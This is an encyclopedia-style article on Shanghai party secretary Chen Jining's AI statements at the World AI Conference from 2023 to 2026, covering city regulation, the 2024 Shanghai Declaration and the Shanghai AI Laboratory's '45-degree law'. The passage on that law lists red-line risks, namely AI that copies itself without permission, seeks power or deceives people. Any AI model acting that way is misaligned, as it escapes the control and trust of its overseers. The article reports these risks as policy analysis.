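# Chen Jining's speeches and statements on AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2023 to 2026

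## Chen Jining, his office and the World AI Conference

Chen Jining (born 1964) is a Chinese politician and environmental engineer who became the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, the city's highest official, in October 2022. The post made him the senior local host of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every year since 2018. China now uses the conference to present its proposals for governing AI worldwide. Chen has been under investigation since 24 November 2026 for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026).

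Chen's views on AI mattered outside Shanghai because he was a possible national leader throughout these four years. Shanghai's party secretary usually sits on the Politburo, the body of about two dozen senior party leaders, and often rises to higher office. Xi Jinping held the post for some months in 2007, and Li Qiang, now premier, and Han Zheng, now vice-president, also held it (The Straits Times, *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports*, 2026). Political observers had considered Chen a good candidate for the Politburo's Standing Committee, its innermost circle, in the reshuffle due in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation*, 2026).

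Chen, who came to politics late, studied environmental engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then took a doctorate at Imperial College London, funded by the Chinese government and the British Council. Biographies date the doctorate to 1992 or 1993. Imperial's thesis record gives 1993, as does *Chen Jining* (2025), an article in the college's student newspaper, Felix. His thesis, *Modelling and control of the activated sludge process* (1993), concerns a method of sewage treatment in which microorganisms feed on the pollutants in wastewater. Chen built a mathematical model of the process, estimated its parameters with data from two English treatment works, and used it to compare ways of controlling a plant disrupted by a storm or badly settling sludge. He found that operators have to act as early as possible once a plant behaves abnormally. He also acknowledged that the model had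 too many parameters.

Chen returned to Tsinghua in 1998 and was its president from 2012 to 2015. He was then minister of environmental protection until 2017, and acting mayor and later mayor of Beijing until he moved to Shanghai. Felix cited Wu Guoguang, a former adviser to a Chinese premier, who thought that Chen's technical background and his ties to Tsinghua, which is also Xi's university, helped his chances of promotion.

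### What a party secretary decides

A Chinese city has both a party secretary and a mayor, and the secretary ranks higher. The secretary leads the municipal party committee and its standing committee, where the mayor is generally his deputy. The party committee decides the city's priorities and important appointments. The mayor heads the municipal government, whose bureaus turn those priorities into budgets, plans and subsidies. In practice the division is less clear, because the same people serve in both the party committee and the government.

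Much of the secretary's work is passing on decisions from above. In May 2023, for instance, after Xi had issued instructions on waste disposal, Chen convened a meeting to call for an "upgraded version" of Shanghai's scheme.

AI policy follows the same pattern. Shanghai can offer companies land, money, computing power and helpful officials, but it cannot make national law or conclude treaties, and it does not set the rules for which chatbots the public may use. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that any model must meet the standards of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before it can launch legally in China. So a Shanghai secretary can largely act himself on what he says about developing AI, but he is mostly speaking for Beijing when he talks about how the world should govern it.

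Chen sits on the Politburo by convention rather than by rule. Bishop (2026) writes in *Another Politburo member goes down* that the Shanghai secretary is "usually" a member, and notes that Xi was only on the Central Committee, the much larger body below the Politburo, when he took the job in March 2007. Every secretary since then has had a seat. The party secretary of Chongqing, another very large city, has one too. The arrangement gives China's financial hub a voice in the party's national policymaking and puts the city under a man who shares responsibility for that policy.

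The Central Committee, rather than Shanghai, appoints the city's party secretary, on the recommendation of the party's personnel department and with the Politburo's approval. When he speaks at a conference in Shanghai, his listeners in Beijing matter more to his future than anyone in the hall. This is probably the most useful fact to keep in mind when reading his speeches.

### The conference

The first WAIC opened on 17 September 2018 and lasted three days. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, read out a congratulatory letter from Xi. According to the summary in Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), Xi described AI as a source of new energy for the economy. He also wrote that it raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government, which countries would have to work out together.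 He expected AI to improve public services and city management, and said China was willing to cooperate with other countries on technology, data and markets. Li replied that the letter had "pointed out the direction" and listed the kinds of AI centre that Shanghai should become.

Seven bodies sponsored that first meeting: the municipal government and six national bodies, which were the central planning commission, the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator, and the academies of sciences and of engineering. By 2023 the China Association for Science and Technology had joined them, according to a press release (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023). The conference has therefore been a national event held in Shanghai from the beginning. The party committee is not a sponsor, and its secretary takes a leading place because of his rank.

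The conference has grown a great deal, though the official figures need some care. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) counts 72,000 "guests" in 2018 and 1,572 in 2025, so the word must have covered ordinary visitors in 2018 and invited participants in 2025. The number of companies is a better measure. More than 200 took part in 2018, more than 400 exhibited in 2023 and more than 800 exhibited in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the exhibition grew from 50,000 to 70,000 square metres. The number of large models on show, the usual Chinese term for big general-purpose systems such as the language model behind a chatbot, rose from more than 30 to more than 40 over the same period.

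Governance became prominent more slowly. In June 2023 the city wanted the conference to be a "technology leader, application showcase, industry accelerator, and governance council", with governance listed last. The programme included forums on governance and the ethics of science, but two plenary sessions dealt with innovation and industry. In 2024 the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. By July 2026 it had become a diplomatic occasion. Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Xi gave the keynote in person and that the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general also addressed the opening. With national leaders giving the speeches, the city secretary has fewer occasions to speak at length.

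### How to read the speeches

Chen's speeches at the conference are available mostly as paraphrased summaries from official sources or newspapers. Readers of these summaries cannot tell how much the editor left out or which words Chen used. Officials have also removed posts about him from the city's websites since the investigation began. Xi's 2026 keynote, by contrast, is available in full in Chinese and English.

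A short item in Xinmin Evening News (2018), a Shanghai paper, is typical of the genre. It reports Li Qiang's meeting with a group of financiers during the first conference. It begins with the central leadership's requirement that Shanghai become an international centre for the economy, finance, trade, shipping and innovation, followed by the duty to carry out "the spirit" of Xi's letter and build a "highland" of AI development. Li's offer of better conditions for finance and investment comes after both. The visitors respond with congratulations, thanks and a promise to expand cooperation. Most of the item describes Li carrying out the routine duties of his job, and only two or three sentences are specific to the occasion.

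The set phrases come from the central leadership and spread quickly. One route is the Politburo study session. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), a commentary on one such session about AI, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who found that these meetings serve, among other things, to send signals to lower officials. Another route is a letter from Xi, such as the one he sent to the 2018 World AI Conference. The bilingual summary in Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) ends with his hope that the guests would "jointly push forward AI for the benefit of humankind". Three days after the opening, Wenhui Daily, another Shanghai paper, published a commentary by Wang (2018), *构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类*. Its headline combines "build the Shanghai highland", the city's own slogan for becoming a leading centre of AI, with Xi's closing line, repeated word for word.

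Some of these phrases last for years. The letter also included a pledge that China would work with other countries to promote development, protect security and share the results. Xinhua's *习近平主席出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话侧记* (2026), a feature on Xi's appearance at the conference eight years later, quotes it again. Chen inherited this vocabulary. If he calls for a "highland" or mentions development and security together, it shows little more than that he is in line with the leadership.

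Changes from earlier texts carry information, whether a new phrase, a missing old one, two items in a different order, or an unusual amount of space for one of them. Xi's own texts give a fairly clear example. The published summaries of the 2018 letter list security among several new problems, between law and employment. In the Chinese text of his 2026 keynote, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), Xi asks for AI to remain always under human control and for timely measures against *shikong* (失控), loss of control. The 2018 summaries contain no such language. Lower officials can safely use a phrase like that once it has appeared in a leader's speech, so it is worth knowing whether a particular official used it before then.

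This method is easy to overdo. An editor may have cut a phrase from a summary to save space, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence would be. A single odd word may be a slip. The method is most reliable when the same change appears in several accounts, or when funding and regulations follow it.

### Safety or security

The word *anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble in translation because it means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and systems that do what nobody intended, and "security" for attackers, theft and sabotage, or the protection of a state. A translator has to choose between the two even though the Chinese speaker did not.

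The clearest example is a draft national standard for generative AI services from May 2024. Its Chinese authors gave it an English title beginning "Basic security requirements", but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" and published it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). They explained in a note that the standard mainly discusses preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. The decision is reasonable, but English readers who associate "AI safety" with keeping powerful systems under control will expect a different document if they see only the title. The standard's appendix lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and CSET's introduction describes the document as primarily an effort to stop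 AI from producing content the party finds objectionable.

Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, explains that the party's official concept of national security covers politics, the economy and culture, and that its primary goal is to protect the party's hold on power.

Analysts disagree about how much this should affect the reading of a Chinese official's remarks about AI *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argues that the term has begun to take in international concerns, including existential risks from AI. China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, urges caution, pointing to standards from March 2025 that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and that put political offences at the top of the list of risks. Its researcher also asked three approved Chinese chatbots,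 in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave a stock answer that listed no programmes, and the third recommended some but added government-sponsored ones.

There is good evidence that *anquan* refers to political control, but it does not rule out the other meaning, AI safety, and the two readings are more compatible than they sound. Xi's 2026 keynote uses both meanings in a single paragraph, first for AI that stays under human control and a few lines later for the security of one country set above that of others. Only the surrounding words show which meaning an official intends. "Loss of control" or "risk assessment" suggests safety, while "national" or "ideological" suggests political control. Often there is too little context to decide, and it is better to leave the word ambiguous than to translate it into a position the speaker may not have held.

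Translation can also change the balance between *anquan* and development. In the Chinese keynote, Xi says that China has always given the two equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security" and omits the equal weight, so someone reading only that version would conclude that Xi was stressing safety.

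## 2023: the opening speech and Shanghai's policy on large models

Chen gave his first address at the conference on 6 July 2023, eight months after he arrived in Shanghai. In those months, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, and Chinese companies and universities had rushed to release their own models the following spring. Xinmin Evening News counted dozens of them by early July and wrote of a "war of a hundred models".

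Shanghai was doing well in this race but was not clearly ahead. Wenhui Daily (2023) cited a report from a research centre of the science ministry that placed the city in the top group of Chinese regions, with Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang. According to the newspaper, Shanghai's Fudan University had been the first in China to release a large model to the public, a chatbot called MOSS, in February. The AI company SenseTime and others in the city followed with general models and specialised ones for weather forecasting and medicine.

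### The speech

Wenhui Daily's 7 July report begins on the front page and sets out Chen's programme for the city on page 3. Chen presented AI mainly as a tool. *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023), a China Daily report, quotes him as wanting AI "to empower all industries more than ever before" as the city improved its economy, quality of life and government. His programme has three commitments, each combining two aims that can conflict.

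Chen said Shanghai should keep its "strategic resolve" and work on foundations that are slow to produce results. He also wanted the city to act faster, find a way of making decisions that suits a changing technology, and promptly revise its priorities. This is difficult for a government that works in five-year plans. The city's AI plan for 2021 to 2025 came out in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT.

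He also wanted breakthroughs in key technologies and an open ecosystem. The city would do all it could to support new algorithms, chip development, more computing power and the building of corpora, the collections of text used to train language models. Chen used "open" to refer to opening more "application scenarios" rather than to open-source software. The phrase is the official term for real settings, such as hospitals, ports and offices, where companies can try out their products. He also wanted companies and researchers to work together more, and hoped a competitive cluster of firms would result.

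The last commitment was to coordinate development with governance, and openness with *anquan* (safety or security). Chen proposed doing this by improving technical standards, safety rules and ethical norms, in the spirit of "technology for good". It is unclear whether by *anquan* he meant protecting the country from outside threats, as the pairing with openness suggests, or making products that do no harm, as the mention of ethical norms suggests.

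The programme is about 280 Chinese characters long. The sentence on governance and *anquan* takes up 55 of them, about a fifth, and the sentence on technology and the ecosystem takes up 107. The governance sentence names no specific risks, such as accidents, misuse, false information, lost jobs or systems that escape human control, nor does it specify which models the rules should cover or who should enforce them. An editor may have cut such details, and a host who wants to attract investors has little reason to list dangers.

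Other speakers that morning were less reserved. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said by video that there was "some chance of a negative future" and that people should do everything possible to prevent it. He also called for regulators to oversee AI because a superintelligence might outsmart people (Wang, *Shanghai in limelight as AI 'highland'*, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe (Huanqiu, *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会*, 2023). Chen, by contrast, spoke of openness and *anquan* as two things that a government has to balance. On page 3, Wenhui Daily listed Musk first among the speakers but left out his warning, and it put "governance and safety" last among the subjects they discussed.

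The organisers also launched four new bodies at the ceremony. One was an alliance for sharing training data for large models, and another was a centre for testing and verifying such models, which was also meant to help companies innovate together. The other two were an investment fund for digital industry, connected with the state telecoms company China Mobile, and a global alliance for AI in manufacturing under the UN's industrial development agency. The training-data alliance and the fund fit Chen's promises on training data and support for companies. Only the testing centre has an obvious connection to safety.

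### What Chen took over from Li Qiang

Li Qiang had opened the conference in 2021 as party secretary, so his speech shows which of Chen's phrases were standard for the post. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021) summarises the speech. Li called for the city to use AI's "head geese effect", to build an intelligent economy, intelligent life and intelligent governance, and to speed up work on a "Shanghai Highland" of AI "with more international influence". He also wanted Shanghai to be the world's best testing ground for AI.

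Chen repeated the phrase about a highland with greater international influence almost word for word. The three fields he named, the economy, quality of life and government, are Li's under slightly different names. The headline of Wenhui Daily's report on Chen mentions AI's "lead goose effect" and its "multiplier effect" on development. The lead goose image, which means that progress in AI pulls other industries along, comes from Xi. The trade site Laoyaoba quotes him as calling AI a strategic technology with a strong "lead goose" effect. The city's December 2021 plan opens with both the lead goose image and the highland phrase.

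Chen probably put more of his own thinking into the pairs, which he returned to in 2026. The summary of Li's speech contains nothing like them, and nothing about safety, ethics or standards. One sentence is too little evidence to conclude that Chen cared more about safety than Li did. The circumstances had also changed, since Li was speaking about a city's digital transformation, and two years later a host could hardly talk about AI without mentioning governance.

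Chen's attention to corpora was also new, but is easier to explain. Developers need enormous amounts of text to train language models, and hardly anyone outside the field had worried about this before ChatGPT.

### The regulation of 2022

Much of Chen's programme was already city law. The standing committee of the municipal legislature had passed a regulation on promoting the AI industry on 22 September 2022, the month before he took office. It came into force on 1 October and was China's first provincial-level regulation of its kind, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022). The regulation covers algorithms, chips, computing power, data sets and the opening of application scenarios, but the Chinese text does not contain the words for large models or corpora.

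Most of the regulation is about helping companies. The city can reward developers with computing power and must make sure that small firms can get some at an affordable price. It can subsidise the first production run of a new AI chip, give important projects priority for electricity and invest through a public AI fund. Public bodies may, with approval, buy innovative products without an open tender. Government offices and state-owned companies must also be the first to adopt the AI uses on a list that the city updates regularly. This requirement matters a great deal to start-ups because it should bring them customers in addition to subsidies.

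Seven of the 72 articles form a chapter on governance and *anquan*. It begins with the party's broad concept of national security and the protection of supply chains, so *anquan* leans towards "security" there. The chapter then divides AI products by risk. Officials are to keep a list of high-risk products and services and check whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For everything else, companies disclose what they are doing beforehand and officials deal with problems afterwards. The legislators did not name any high-risk products and left the details to the municipal government.

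Enforcement is deliberately lenient. City departments may list minor offences that they will not punish, and may deal with offenders through criticism, education and warning talks. They may also try "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision and looser rules.

The regulation provides for an expert committee on ethics, which writes guidelines, advises the government, encourages companies to set up their own safeguards, and assesses the potential risks of AI in sensitive fields such as health and public safety. The regulation does not give the committee power to stop a product. A separate article bans products that endanger national security or public safety, harm users or their privacy, or discriminate by ethnicity, sex, age or religion. It also prohibits companies from using algorithms to overcharge particular customers. Testing is voluntary, but the city "encourages"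 companies to have their algorithms assessed and, where the public interest is involved, to send officials a report and explain in plain language how the system works.

Shanghai law therefore covered standards, safety rules and ethical norms before Chen called for them. The legislators also wanted "agile" governance, meaning rules that keep up with the technology. (The official English version, Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has "flexible governance and safety and security".) Chen used the word somewhat differently, applying it to the government's own choice of priorities, which has more to do with competition than with regulation.

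### Mosu Space and the list of uses

Shanghai and its Xuhui district opened Mosu Space, a centre for start-ups working on large models, on 28 September 2023, twelve weeks after the speech. Guangming Daily (2023) lists the five shared services at the centre, which is on the Xuhui riverfront, as open data, testing and evaluation, the allocation of computing power, help with finance, and general services. Start-ups building large models need expensive chips, large amounts of text and patient investors, and can rarely get all three alone. Computing power was especially scarce at the time. Shanghai was also competing with Beijing, which had announced vouchers for computing power and already had more than a hundred companies working on large models.

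In December the city issued the list of demonstration uses that the regulation required. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023) contains 21 uses. The first three, which it calls "leading" uses and which the city wanted companies to explore, are industry applications of large models, robots that learn from their surroundings, and AI for scientific research. Another fifteen were ready to spread more widely, including detecting faulty goods, screening medical images, personalised tutoring and virtual presenters for shopping broadcasts. The last three combine several technologies in one large place, such as an airport or an exhibition centre.

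The list contains very little about making AI itself safer. Two passages, one in the introduction and the other in the entry on virtual presenters, make "safety and compliance" a precondition, but neither explains what a company has to do to meet it. Elsewhere, safety appears as a benefit of AI, such as fewer factory accidents or more reliable electrical substations. One entry describes software that analyses surveillance video and warns officials of dangerous crowds at stations and tourist sights.

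Chen visited Mosu Space in February 2024 and met there with companies and researchers, including SenseTime, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the model developers MiniMax and StepFun. Nearly 60 firms had moved in by then, less than half a year after the opening, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Chen Jining investigated Mosu Space* (2024). The official account calls the visit "on-site office work", a practice in which a leader brings the responsible officials along to settle problems on the spot. Chen told the officials to follow up quickly on the companies' requests and come back with practical measures.

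His remarks that day follow the 2023 programme closely in two respects. He described AI as a long-term strategic task and also spoke of urgency. He promised computing power, corpora, skilled people and capital to companies with potential, and asked for large-scale applications that others could copy. However, in the speech Chen said the city would promptly revise its priorities and direction, whereas at Mosu Space he wanted officials to support companies in revising theirs. He may have concluded that companies were better placed to judge where the technology was going, or he may only have been being polite to his hosts.

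Chen asked about the companies' technology, products and business models. The account omits the third part of the programme, and the summary of his remarks does not mention risk, ethics or standards. The word "security" appears once in the English version, in reference to amenities around the site for people who live and work there.

### Where the money and the rules went

Technology and the open ecosystem received nearly all the new money and most of the new institutions in these months. Mosu Space, the training-data alliance, the China Mobile fund and the list of uses all supported them, and the regulation had already given the city the means to pay for more. The long-term outlook and agility that Chen paired had no budget or institution of their own. They are visible mostly in how quickly Mosu Space opened and in Chen going there in person to deal with companies' complaints.

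People other than Chen wrote most of the rules on governance and *anquan*. The city's regulation predates his time in office, and the important new rules of 2023 came from Beijing, where the Cyberspace Administration and six other national bodies issued interim measures for generative AI services a week after his speech. According to Guangming Daily, the measures give equal weight to development and *anquan*, with "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type of service. Since such rules are a national matter, the lack of a local equivalent is weak evidence that Chen was indifferent to the subject.

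But the same article in Guangming Daily, a national party newspaper, openly discusses the fear that AI might slip out of human control. The experts it cites thought this was still far off, and Qiu Xipeng, a computer scientist at Fudan, said there was no need to worry much in the short term because people still set models' training goals. Chen could have discussed the subject in the same terms in July without any political risk.

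Shanghai's clearest opportunity to act on safety locally was through testing, which was the work of the new centre from the conference and one of the five services at Mosu Space. Developers can use such facilities to find out what harm a model might do, or to show customers how capable it is. In its account of Chen's visit, the city presented evaluation as a service for the companies based there, alongside finance and computing power.

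## 2024: the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

Chen's part in the 2024 opening was smaller than the year before. On 4 July he released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, according to *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), a report in Shine, Shanghai's English-language daily. Premier Li Qiang, Chen's predecessor in Shanghai, gave the keynote. The reports in Shine and China Daily do not mention an address by Chen or identify who presided. The official account, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), also omits both and names Chen only in its last line, among those who attended.

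*Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (China Daily, 2024) quotes Chen briefly. He said the declaration aimed to promote AI's development and security, joint governance and shared benefits. He looked forward to a "positive response" from governments, scientists and industry, "so that we can work together to promote AI to benefit mankind". The newspaper printed the same sentence in slightly different English a week later, so the exact wording is the translator's. Most of the sentence paraphrases the declaration's last paragraph, and its ending is the closing line of Xi's 2018 letter to the conference, so little of it can be Chen's own.

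### Why the premier came

The meeting had become part of China's foreign policy. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. This was two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, as Huang points out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*.

The initiative is a short list of principles. Its Chinese text states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. Anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and the major powers in particular should be careful with military AI. The text gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). Another passage opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI. The Lowy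 Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this passage a "thinly veiled broadside at the United States".

Huw Roberts, a researcher at Oxford and the British defence think tank RUSI, thinks China acted partly from weakness. In *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (Roberts, 2024), he writes that Western states had led most earlier international work on AI principles, at times intending to exclude China. ChatGPT then surprised Chinese policymakers. When the British prime minister and the UN secretary-general both took up AI governance in 2023, China risked being left out again.

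Shanghai already had a large annual conference with foreign guests, and Li Qiang promoted it at the Davos forum in January 2024. By June, the list of nine hosts that the Shanghai Municipal Government gave the press began with the foreign ministry, which had not been an original sponsor. Three days before the opening, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping countries build their AI capacity. Wenhui Daily published a comment after the conference noting that the six earlier meetings had kept to the theme of development and that this was the first clearly labeled "AI governance".

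Li made three proposals. He wanted countries to cooperate on innovation through joint research, cross-border data flows and free trade in equipment. He wanted them to help developing countries, small firms and ordinary people get cheap access to AI. He also wanted them to work through an international mechanism open to all to agree on rules and standards that would keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Free trade in equipment would especially benefit China, because the United States restricts Chinese purchases of advanced chips.

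### The text

The declaration has a preamble and five parts. The version published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is a few pages long. Its preamble acknowledges "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" and supports developing AI while "ensuring safety, reliability, controllability and fairness in the process". Xi's initiative lists the same four qualities in the same order, but says countries should keep improving them, which is a little weaker than "ensuring" them.

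The first and longest part of the declaration, on development, has seven of the nineteen paragraphs in the five parts. It covers research in fields from medicine to farming, shared research resources, training, and faster adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining. It also includes a promise to monitor and reduce AI's effect on jobs. Several clauses on access call for a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, no "technical barriers", and equal rights for all countries. The part ends with a call to respect each country's laws, social system and cultural traditions, which would also protect China's controls on chatbot output.

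The declaration's section on safety has five paragraphs, starting with data security and privacy. The section calls on developers to make AI that people can review, monitor and trace, with human decision-making and supervision as the basis. It encourages each country to set up ethical review and tests based on a system's level of risk, and calls on industry to adopt "agile" rules for itself. The remaining paragraphs cover hacking, disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, terrorists and criminals, and the theft of personal data.

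Nearly all of these dangers come from people misusing AI or mishandling data. The declaration does not describe a system escaping its operators' control, although "controllability" and human supervision could cover it. The declaration also leaves out military AI, which Xi's initiative had mentioned nine months earlier.

The third part, on governance, supports the UN as the "main channel" and a larger say for developing countries. Countries would strengthen accountability and share their methods of testing and certifying AI. The fourth part provides for public consultation, surveys and better public knowledge of AI and its safety. The fifth returns to the uses of AI, mainly in sustainable development, health care, education and elderly care.

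China was already doing much of this, and Shanghai's 2022 regulation contained several of the same measures. The Shanghai Declaration invited other countries to do the same.

### Who issued it

The declaration's sentences begin with "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", as in a communiqué between governments, but it has no signatories and never identifies "we". Official and press accounts differ on who issued it. The foreign ministry names the conference, China Daily names the city, and Shine describes the declaration as "representing China's stance". Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treats it as a statement by China and reports wide support among those attending. The guests included the head of a UN agency, but their support does not commit their governments to anything.

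The declaration is not binding. It contains no deadlines, budget or complaints procedure, and it does not create an organisation. China proposed one only a year later.

The declaration is also poor evidence of what Chen himself believed, since the main ideas were Xi's. But after releasing it in July 2024, he could use its wording to talk about traceable systems, human supervision or risk-based testing. Any silence on these subjects in his later remarks is therefore harder to attribute to political caution.

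### Critics and defenders

Roberts finds the declaration short and vague, and of "little significance" on its own. He is more critical of the policy behind it, arguing that China speaks of including everyone but has mostly built partnerships against Western dominance, through the BRICS group of emerging economies and the G77 group of developing countries. China also declined to sign an agreement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which he thinks could indicate reluctance to join efforts that neither China nor the UN leads. Roberts doubts that the UN can handle many of the problems, because it is gridlocked and AI is such a general technology.

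The declaration promises to fight the use of AI to manipulate opinion. The Lowy Institute accuses the Chinese government of doing this itself, including during Taiwan's election in January 2024. Lowy was criticizing Xi's initiative, but its criticism also applies to the declaration.

Cai Cuihong (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends the declaration in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* as a way to put Xi's initiative into practice, with "concrete strategies" for cooperation. She stresses that cooperation under it has no membership requirement, so it could reduce the division of AI governance into rival groups. She also considers China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed at the British summit. She acknowledges that China has long lagged behind in building international mechanisms and that its cooperation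 with other countries lacks depth.

Roberts is right about the detail, since it is hard to find a strategy in the declaration concrete enough to check later. Cai has a point about openness, because the declaration excludes no country, but openness is easy to offer when joining carries no duties.

The two sides also mean somewhat different things by governance. Wenhui Daily's commentator considered it more urgent for AI governance to keep poorer countries from falling behind than to deal with false information or breaches of privacy. On this view, a country can improve governance by spreading AI faster. Shanghai's government wanted to attract AI companies, so it would have had no difficulty with that. More generally, it seems fair to say, as Sheehan (2024) does in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that concern about AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained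 linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, showed the plenary session a graph with AI's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, Xinmin Evening News reported. If both improve at the same rate, progress follows a 45-degree line. But Zhou said capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was scattered and mostly came after developers had built a model. He called the result "lame" development, in the sense of limping.

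Zhou's "45-degree law" is a rule for developers. Progress may stray briefly from the 45-degree line, but it should not stay below it, where systems are too powerful for the available safeguards, or above it for long, where excessive caution would hold back research and industry. Zhou proposed three stages for reaching this balance. Developers first train a model to follow human preferences, then learn to intervene in its workings and find out what causes its behaviour, and finally build systems that can examine the likely effects of their own actions. He thought most work was still at the first stage.

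China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes Zhou as saying that only 1 percent of investment went to safety. Wenhui Daily printed a similar figure heard at the conference, but for computing power rather than investment, with 99 percent going to better performance and less than 1 percent to safety. Neither newspaper explains how its figure was calculated, so the figures are best taken as a rough indication that safety gets very little.

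That December, the laboratory's paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further. It marks a "red line" region far below the diagonal for dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible. Its five examples are AI that copies or improves itself without permission, seeks power, helps build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. They come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. A "yellow line" gives earlier warning, and models above it would need much stricter tests than the basic ones required below it.

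The thresholds are more useful than the angle. Capability and safety have no common unit, and a line's slope depends on the scale of its axes, so nobody can measure whether a company is at 45 degrees or 30. As a picture, though, the law closely matches the party's formula of equal weight for development and *anquan*. Chinese leaders present equal weight as something they already practise, while Zhou used almost the same idea to say that AI developers were far from achieving it.

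The laboratory continued this work with *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained first for general ability and then for ability and safety together, and concludes that both can improve at the same time. The result is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show whether companies will pay for it. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, also published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* considers the framework a significant step for risk evaluation in China, where the field is still much less developed than in the United States and Britain.

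Other speakers also went further than the declaration. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the plenary session that AI might become powerful enough to threaten human survival. Wenhui Daily's report on a talk by Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, includes *shikong* (loss of control) among the technical challenges. Xi used the word in his keynote two years later. Xue also warned that regulating too far ahead of the technology would discourage the industry. Gary Marcus, an American critic of the large AI companies, suggested by video that independent experts should test AI before its wide release, as in aviation. The declaration encourages testing but does not require it before release or call for independent testers.

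### The deals

Shanghai continued to promote its AI industry alongside the diplomacy. Official sources cited by China Daily presented both the declaration and a new UN centre for AI in manufacturing as part of the effort to build an AI "highland". The centre provided a base in the city for the manufacturing alliance launched at the 2023 conference.

Companies signed 24 large industrial projects with a total investment of more than 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion), according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). Buyers in 132 groups made 126 requests for products, worth an estimated 15 billion yuan. These figures are planned investments and expected purchases, and the city did not report how much companies had spent. More than 300,000 people visited the conference, nearly twice as many as in 2023.

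One forum produced guidelines for humanoid robots. The 30 rules, in six sections, cover human rights and safety in the robots' development and use. Eighteen humanoid robots were on show in the exhibition halls.

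## 2025 and 2026: a world AI organisation in Shanghai, and the investigation of Chen

Chen attended the conference's opening in 2025 and presided over it in 2026, but the official accounts do not record a speech by him in either year. Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote in 2025 and Xi gave it in 2026. Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and Xi announced its founding a year later. Chen spoke about AI on smaller occasions, mainly meetings with foreign scientists, a study session for the city's leaders and a visit to a research institute.

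### Hinton in Shanghai

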